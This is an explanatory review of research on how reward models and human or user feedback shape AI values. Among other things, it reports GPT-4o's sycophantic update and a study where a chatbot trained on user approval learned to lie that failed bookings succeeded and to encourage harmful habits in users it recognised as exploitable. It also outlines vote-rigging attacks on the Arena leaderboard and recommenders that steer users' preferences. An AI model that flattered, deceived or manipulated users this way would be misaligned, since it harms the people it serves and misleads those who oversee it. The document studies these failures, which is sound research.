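A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may already favour some values before it sees any human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated this influence by keeping the preference data and training settings the same and changing the base model, the reverse of Ali and colleagues' experiment.

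Researchers gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and measured how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before any reward training.

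Training on human preferences then narrowed the gap, which was widest at the start. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together, and a model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. In another pair of reward models, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference.

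The base model probably matters most on questions that the preference data rarely cover, because the reward model then has little to go on except what it learned before seeing that data. When thousands of annotators compare answers with and without some feature, their labels largely determine the feature's reward. A shift in annotators' views would therefore have more influence on common subjects than on rare ones, though Christian and colleagues did not test this.

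Their experiment concerned achievement and relationships, not politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. Annotators' political views may not be the only cause. The researchers also trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the few political examples, and these models still favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases.

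A reward model can lean left without learning from anyone's political opinions. Differences in writing style did not explain most of this lean, and Fulay and colleagues do not settle what causes it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote their test statements and may have made one side's arguments more appealing. They also cite earlier work in which language models began further to the right and moved left during later training, so human feedback may still contribute.

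Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of different groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly (an average rank correlation of 0.67). They best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education, which is hard to explain by a simple left-wing bias. This may be partly a statistical effect, because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will look closest to whichever group is most divided.

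None of these studies trained the same base model separately on liberals' and conservatives' labels and then measured the political leaning of each version. The experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closest, but it measured emotional awareness. Until someone measures political leaning this way, we can't infer much about annotators' politics from a reward model's politics.

A reward model's preferences can also differ from those of its annotators. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that AI preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A model may therefore exaggerate a weak tendency in its labels.

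### An instruction to ignore social media

Researchers building one large preference dataset told annotators to "avoid being influenced by external factors such as social media trends". They also told them to rely only on their personal opinions, not on what the company or others might value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the public dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator chose the best of four AI answers, both to set prompts and to prompts of their own.

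This may reduce compliance by discouraging people from looking up what is popular or choosing what they think others would like. But it can't remove an influence that the annotator hasn't noticed. To follow it fully, annotators would have to know which of their opinions came from social media, work out what they would otherwise think, and correct their answers by the right amount. A person who has internalised an opinion experiences it as their own, and could choose the answer it favours while sincerely following both instructions. Warnings and awareness of bias also gave little protection in the repetition and debating studies.

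The project's quality checks targeted careless work. Some training tasks offered only one relevant answer, and auditors reviewed annotators' written reasons for their choices. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these checks. An annotator who sincerely held an opinion picked up from a feed would pass easily. Zhang and colleagues did not compare annotators who received the instruction with a group that didn't, so its effect is unknown.

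It is also debatable whether this kind of influence is an error. The dataset is meant to record what people in five countries prefer, and outside influences shape everyone's preferences. The influence is a clearer problem when developers treat the labels as a neutral standard of quality, or when a platform's ranking has shifted many annotators' preferences in the same direction.

### When the answers are too similar

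Annotators can express a preference only if the answers give them a choice. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers often don't offer one on social values. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of sets included an answer reflecting traditional values, on average across 21 models. Prompting the models for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

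They then tested how much this limits what a model can learn. An AI judge stood in for annotators and picked whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition or survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security). The researchers trained a small Llama model on these choices. The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the value than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

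| Value the judge preferred | Usual answers from one model | Usual answers from 21 models | Answers prompted to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular and rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

This is good evidence that annotators' beliefs sometimes have little effect on training. Even annotators who nearly always preferred traditional values would barely have changed this model if they had chosen between one model's usual answers. But Community Alignment uses the varied answers so that models can learn from people whose values are usually missing. This would also make it easier for a model to learn opinions that annotators had picked up from a feed.

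### Asking annotators to examine their own judgement

Even if an instruction can't remove hidden influences, reflection may reveal some of them. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating", in which annotators consider how their own position affects a judgement. Thirty crowd workers first described their social identities. They then judged the fairness of short texts in two rounds, noting which parts of their background felt relevant, highlighting the words that had influenced them and explaining their reasoning. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

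The exercise encouraged workers to think more slowly and pay more attention to other people's perspectives. Some acknowledged the limits of their knowledge, and some reconsidered their views. It was also emotionally demanding, because workers had to draw on and disclose personal experiences.

The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the resulting labels were less biased. A change of view after reflection isn't necessarily a correction, and people can report only the influences they recognise. The exercise was also slow, averaging 32 minutes for the introduction and two rounds of judgement. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using such information selectively. For social media, it might help to ask annotators where they had come across a claim before, which is easier to answer than whether it influenced them.

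### A rough estimate from feed to label

No study has measured how a feed changes people's judgements of AI answers, but two results allow a rough estimate. In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed made political opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, conservative politics correlated at −0.374 with rating prejudiced posts as offensive. Multiplying the two (0.12 × 0.374) gives an estimated shift of 0.045 standard deviations towards rating such posts as less offensive.

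Suppose annotators would be evenly split between two answers, but one contains a remark of this kind. If their preferences follow a bell curve, the shift raises that answer's share of wins from 50% to about 51.8%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model would give that answer a bonus of about 0.07, roughly half the 0.15 in the earlier worked example.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

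- Both studies measured the same kind of political difference, on comparable scales.
- The correlation is causal, so someone whose politics change will rate posts as people with the new politics do.
- Every annotator has switched to the feed and shifted by the average amount, and the shift lasts until they start work.
- Judgements of offensive posts carry over to comparisons of AI answers.
- A single choice is as closely related to politics as an average over five posts.
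- Guidelines, other annotators and the base model do not weaken the effect.

Most of these probably make the estimate too high. If only half the annotators had switched to the feed, the bonus would be about 0.04. With the weaker correlation for swearing, it would be about 0.03 in the opposite direction, because conservatives found swearing more offensive. The uncertainty in the feed experiment alone gives a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.13.

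Results from the models that Ali and colleagues trained suggest a smaller effect. If liberals and conservatives are the two halves of a bell curve, their averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, so a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is only 7.5% of that distance. The same proportion of the 0.049 gap in emotional awareness is less than 0.004, which would be very hard to detect.

Heavy optimisation could still make a small bonus matter. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (λ = 0.1), a bonus of 0.07 would raise the chatbot's chance of choosing the answer that receives it from 50% to about 67%.

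### Guidelines, mixed pools, factual tasks and AI feedback

Detailed guidelines probably work best at limiting the influence of annotators' own opinions when the feature being rated is easy to define. They offer little protection when a project asks for personal opinions. Brady and colleagues gave annotators a precise definition of outrage, and politically mixed groups agreed almost as well as uniform ones. Ali and colleagues also supplied definitions, but conservatives and liberals still gave different ratings. In 85.3% of cases, people rating the same answer did not all choose the same point on a five-point scale, though this figure includes one-point differences. Sap and colleagues add that some toxicity datasets with detailed definitions are still biased against African American English.

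Mixed pools of annotators cancel shifts in opposite directions but not shared ones, and they are hard to assemble. Sap and colleagues tried to recruit a politically diverse group but got 59% liberals and 29% conservatives. Zhang and colleagues tried to match the people who use generative AI in each country but missed their targets by a wide margin. They later built subsets, which include 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but not by politics.

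Factual tasks offer better protection from annotators' beliefs, because a reference answer can override an annotator's opinion. Without one, annotators must rely on their own idea of truth, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people mean different things by truth. Training on facts also doesn't guarantee a politically neutral model, since Fulay and colleagues' models leaned left. That lean isn't evidence that annotators' beliefs affect models, though, because the models learned only which statements were true.

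Replacing annotators with AI judges, which don't scroll through feeds, would prevent new shifts of this kind until developers updated the judges, but it would not make the feedback neutral. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models with voters on 46 policy questions and placed every model on the Democratic side. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), human experts and language models showed the same partisan pattern when they judged the ideology of news articles. For example, positive sentiment towards Democratic politicians made an article seem more left-wing to both groups.

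Written principles don't fully keep bias out of preference data. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but a reward model trained on Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) attributes part of language models' political leaning to online data, so social media may also influence AI judges through the text they learn from. If a single AI judge labels everything, there are no other annotators to dilute any bias it has.

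### Training on votes instead of annotators

Developers can also skip annotators and train directly on engagement signals. For *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), using up to 100,000 pairs from each community. They argue that annotators may choose the more respectable answer over the one they would enjoy, and that engagement better reveals their real preferences.

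But votes have their own biases. Early upvotes can inflate a comment's final score, as the fake ones did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. A model trained on the inflated scores would learn this bias directly from the votes, even if nobody had internalised it.

Li and colleagues wanted to model what particular communities like, and votes are a sensible target for that. The models learned, for instance, that a forum for historians values long answers and one about malicious compliance values sarcasm. The risk is greater if a developer uses votes as a general measure of quality, because the model would then learn what a community approves of along with what makes an answer good.

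## Recommenders and chatbots that change the people they learn from

A model trained on votes or clicks may learn from people whom an earlier version of the same system has influenced. A recommender, the software that chooses posts or videos for a feed, shows people content, records what they click on and updates itself to get more clicks. If the content has changed people's tastes, the recommender is learning preferences that it helped to create. The same thing can happen with chatbots when developers train them on users' ratings.

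Better measurement can't fully solve this problem. Even with a perfect record of what people want before and after using a system, a developer would still have to decide which of those wishes the system should satisfy.

### Making users easier to satisfy

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender whose users' preferences can change. The simulation represents a person's preferences and each item of content as arrows, and the more closely the two arrows align, the more the person values the item. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the person picks an item, usually one they value. In this model, their preferences then shift slightly towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy.

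A recommender that maximizes engagement over many steps can do so by finding better content for people's existing tastes or by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to serve. A taste may be easier to serve because more content exists for it, or because people who hold it respond more strongly or predictably. Engagement figures don't distinguish between these strategies, so a system that completely replaced someone's tastes would score well as long as the person kept clicking.

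In the simulation, the incentive to change people's preferences comes from predictability. A person's chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently they choose what they value most. Suppose a selection has equal numbers of two kinds of item, worth 1 and 0 to the person. Someone with a β of 1 picks the better kind 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time, so the same selection gets more engagement from the second person. The researchers made β peak at 1 in one region of preferences and at 4 in another, and started everyone between the two.

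Researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. The long-term system pushed people's preferences towards a single point. The short-term system did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences drifted in the opposite direction.

To discourage this steering, Carroll and colleagues changed what the long-term system was trained to maximise. They still rewarded it for an item's value to the person at the time, but gave equal weight to the item's value under the preferences the person started with and under those they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers treat these two sets of preferences as safe baselines. A system that moves people's preferences far from both receives less reward, because the content it shows them would no longer appeal to them under either baseline.

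| Recommender | Value to people at the time | Value by their initial preferences | Value by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by people's original standards. The penalty reversed this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalised system got 30% less than the unpenalised long-term system, which a company might not accept. Its better scores in the last two columns are also expected, since the researchers trained it on those measures.

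A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what people saw and chose. A penalised recommender trained with this model still scored far higher on the sum of the three measures than an unpenalised one (15.52 against 3.36). This suggests that a company could test a recommender for steering before releasing it, at least if real people behave somewhat like the simulated ones.

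That is a big assumption. The researchers chose a setup in which the long-term system would have an incentive to steer people, so the simulation shows how steering can arise but not how often. The baselines are also debatable. A random feed is a poor approximation of life without a recommender, and a penalty for leaving the baseline would also discourage a system from introducing someone to music they come to love.

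### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should aim for when it can change people's goals. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, the Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. The researchers instead let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state" (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. The same action can then earn a high score from the person at one time and a low score at another.

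Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets −100, then +100, then +100, so from the third step onwards, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

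There is no obvious alternative either. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found a serious problem with each. The table shows five of these objectives.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one having the experience | It can pay to convert Bob |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
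| The person at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | It can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | People change anyway | The system can't aim to help them develop further |
| Every version of the person | No version is worse off than without the system | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Relying on a person's initial judgement can even change them in ways they later regret. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life while he is miserable.

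The other three objectives are to optimise one step at a time, to forbid any influence on preferences, and to pick one set of preferences as the correct one. Optimising one step at a time still rewards clickbait, which people click on immediately and find disappointing later. Forbidding influence often leaves the system unable to do anything useful, and picking the correct preferences requires the moral judgement that the formalism was supposed to help with.

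RLHF comes closest to the second row of the table, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled them, their judgement already reflects that. The same problem arises when a social media feed has changed annotators' views before they start work. A developer who trains on their current labels has in effect chosen their later views over their earlier ones. Collecting new labels might not help, since the annotators may express the changed views again.

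Whether that choice is wrong can't be determined from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers as Bob's, so whether a change of view is legitimate depends on facts that the numbers leave out.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends the problem to a population with personal AI assistants. In its simulation, each assistant gradually updates its estimate of its user's values, and the user's values move towards that estimate. An assistant that updates slowly therefore pulls its user back towards values they used to hold. When social conditions change, strong influence can leave people stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Users may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are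 out of date. These results depend on the assumption that an assistant has more influence on its user the more closely it matches their values.

Giving feedback might also change people, even if the AI never tries to persuade them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. An annotator comparing answers on an unfamiliar subject might therefore form a preference by choosing one, and then apply that preference to later answers. That research did not test whether this happens in AI annotation.

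### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

Like votes on Reddit, users' thumbs-up ratings can shape a model without changing anyone's mind. In 2025 they helped make GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. After an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

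In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The account is good evidence that approval ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it can't show how much of the change they caused.

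OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval, which is unlikely to reveal a fault that users like. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and most of the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' positive response.

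In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But the simulated recommender that planned for the long term changed its users most. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps only if the harm eventually lowers people's ratings, which may not happen if the chatbot has changed what they approve of.

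### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on approval changes a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

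Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree with even their most extreme views. When a booking failed because of a technical error, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good experience if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, because users who took the harmful option rated it higher afterwards. This experiment is the closest to the loop in recommenders, because the chatbot got better ratings by first changing what users did. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

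They also tested what happens when few users reward bad behaviour. In conversations styled as therapy, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, but behaved properly with everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users, and the model scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

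Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking experiment, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot began to discourage people from travelling instead.

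Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how common such feedback is. Paid annotators should also be harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator who will judge its answer. It can still learn what works on annotators in general, and if their views shifted in the same direction, more of them would respond to the same thing.

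### Voters who became harder to please

Arena, the public site where people vote on anonymous AI answers, provides a rare record of how real people judge AI over time. Voters can choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions stayed fixed, so if the verdicts on a pair of models changed, the models themselves were unlikely to be the cause.

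For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The trend remained after the researchers accounted for the language, difficulty and subject of people's questions, and for changes to the site.

The voters themselves appear to have changed. Votes from the same internet address became harsher over time, and newcomers' first recorded votes were harsher in 2024 than in 2023. When the researchers estimated the trend from votes on other models and subtracted it from each model's results, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Whatever the cause, people's real judgements of AI answers shifted in the same direction.

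The most likely cause is that better chatbots raised people's expectations. If so, AI systems changed the people who judge them without any attempt at persuasion. Voters weren't harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, which suggests a gradual change rather than an immediate contrast. The voting data can't be used to separate the effect of using better chatbots from the effect of hearing others praise or criticise them, including on social media.

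The shift had much less effect on which answer people preferred. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons between two answers may therefore be safer training data than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which depend on what a person currently considers good enough. But this evidence concerns a general rise in standards. If people's political views shifted in a way that favoured one answer, comparisons would still reflect that shift.

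### Manipulating the vote

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a two-step attack on Arena's rankings. The attacker first uses the words in each anonymous answer to identify which model wrote it, which the researchers could do with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for or against the target model whenever it appears.

In simulations based on past votes, moving one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. Casting them took about 206,000 attempts, because the attacker had to wait for the site to select that model. The site's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts, and they were adding logins and other protections to existing limits on bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that some strategies could raise a model's rank with only hundreds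 of new votes by also manipulating comparisons that didn't include that model. These results also came from historical data, not attacks on the live site.

Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing a very small number of votes can change which model comes first, and leaderboards for other tasks, such as web design and search, are similarly fragile. A small bias shared among voters could therefore decide which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

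Developers can also adapt their models to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

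This shows that a developer can tune a model to a particular audience, though the gain may have come from learning the kinds of questions voters ask rather than their biases. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

### How far chatbots move opinion

A chatbot can influence its own training through people's beliefs only if it changes what people think in ordinary use. Most experiments guarantee a persuasive interaction. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its views, and another in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. People may seldom have such conversations outside a study.

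Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 Americans. They built a chatbot and had participants use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

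| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 (percentage points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Adjusting for people who never received the arguments only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a sustained argument.

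The open conversation may look stronger partly because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. But part of the effect lasted in a side experiment, where they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

If annotators were evenly divided on a question and all shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in the same direction, about 51.4% would prefer one kind of answer, and a reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.05 for it. A shift of 0.36 would produce a bonus of about 0.58. These figures assume that the change carries over fully to judgements of AI answers and that the chatbot pushes everyone the same way. The chatbot in this experiment argued against each person's existing view, so the shifts would largely cancel in an evenly divided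 pool.

Training on approval may discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages from the covert conversations and scored both kinds of reply with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. People who had used the covert version also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A chatbot trained to please its users is therefore more likely to agree with them, as GPT-4o did, than to argue. Agreement might still strengthen the views people already hold, but Velez and colleagues tested only arguments against those views.

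Ordinary users seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, but an annotator assigned to contested political questions may read AI arguments about them all day. Annotators would usually see two competing answers instead of having a conversation aimed at changing their mind, which could weaken the effect on their opinions. To measure that effect, researchers could survey annotators before and after several weeks of this work, along with a comparison group assigned to nonpolitical questions.

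## Asking the same people again: the kidney-allocation study

If annotators were surveyed before and after weeks of political work, their answers might change because of the work, but also because people's answers normally vary from one time to the next, as they did in the Leipzig experiment. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by repeatedly asking people to choose between two options, as annotators do when they compare AI answers.

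### Sixty choices per session

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight facts about each patient, such as how many years of life the transplant would add, how many children depended on the patient and how many violent crimes the patient had committed. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the study understates how much answers would change in a wider pool.

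The researchers repeated six comparisons twice in every session, shuffling the facts and the patients' positions on the screen each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. Two were easy, with one patient better off on seven of the eight facts. Two were harder. In one of these, Patient A was obese and had no children, but had no criminal record and didn't drink. Patient B was a normal weight and had three children, but had committed two violent crimes and used to have one alcoholic drink a day. The other four facts were the same for both. In the last two comparisons, each patient was better off on four facts.

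### Two measures of stability

The first measure, response stability, is how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated comparison:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the comparison

Suppose someone sees a comparison eight times over four sessions and chooses Patient A six times. Their response stability is 6/8, or 0.75, so they went against their usual answer 25% of the time. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 0.64 over eight showings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

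This measure ignores the order of the answers. A person who chose A six times and then B twice may have changed their mind, while a person who switched back and forth was probably unsure throughout, but both score 0.75.

The second measure, model stability, looks for changes in how a person decides. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

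model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each model picks Patient A half the time, the two will agree on 50% of comparisons by chance. If they agree on 80%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

### How often people changed their answers

On average, people went against their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent on the two easy comparisons. The 20% rate is more than half the rate that guessing would produce.

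Results are similar for other moral questions. *How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes a study that asked people twice, six to eight days apart, whether someone should act in dilemmas that involve sacrificing a person. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases people made a judgement on one occasion that they did not make on the other.

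In the kidney study, answers were less stable when a choice was close for that person, when the person weighed more facts and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The result for close choices doesn't support this, because random noise would also make answers to close choices less stable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose opinions never change will still choose the lower-scoring option 12% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and 38% when they differ by 0.5.

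Model stability is better evidence that people changed how they decided. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models based on only 60 answers are imprecise and would disagree somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, but that imprecision wouldn't grow with time.

The researchers then split people at the median of each measure. 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both and 104 were stable on only one. People with stable answers came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both considered the most facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

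### Predicting people who change

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict participants' choices. When they trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict every answer from someone who answers the same question both ways.

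After the network was trained, its errors became more frequent as people who were unstable on both measures answered more questions. This trend was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Constant noise would produce a constant error rate, so within about two weeks, some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

Even so, neither stability measure shows whether people changed in the same direction, which matters most for a reward model. Suppose 1,000 annotators are evenly split between two answers, and 200 of them choose differently when asked again, so individual instability is 20%. If 100 move each way, the split stays even and the reward model's scores don't change. If 120 move towards the first answer and 80 move away from it, 54% now prefer the first answer, and the reward model gives it a bonus of about 0.16.

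### Answers without a settled preference

Keswani and colleagues mostly treat participants as having preferences that may change, while Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no preference at all. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot.

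They looked for both in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score AI responses. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) as 89 and then 15. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to mistakes such as not reading the response.

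These examples show that some labels carry almost no information, but not how many. The researchers selected only cases with large differences, and classified them using their own judgement of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. Earlier in their search, they found 136 inconsistent pairs of scores, but only 65 involved identical responses. In the others, the annotator may have liked one response better.

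Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful it would be to answer a request, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The figure was 24.2% for two ways of asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated one version 100 and the other 0. It was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

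If people construct their preferences when asked, feeds may affect labels without changing anyone's beliefs. Posts that annotators read that morning could influence what comes to mind when they judge a political answer. The effect might fade within hours, but it could still shift many annotators together if they had all seen the same popular story. Neither Keswani and colleagues nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested this.

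### Checking the 18.6% figure

The appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper suggests that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed fewer verdicts on harm than the reported 18.6%. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators from the whole pool, the more consistent half and the less consistent half, and took a majority vote in each group. The more consistent half gave a different verdict from the whole pool on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half did so on 11.

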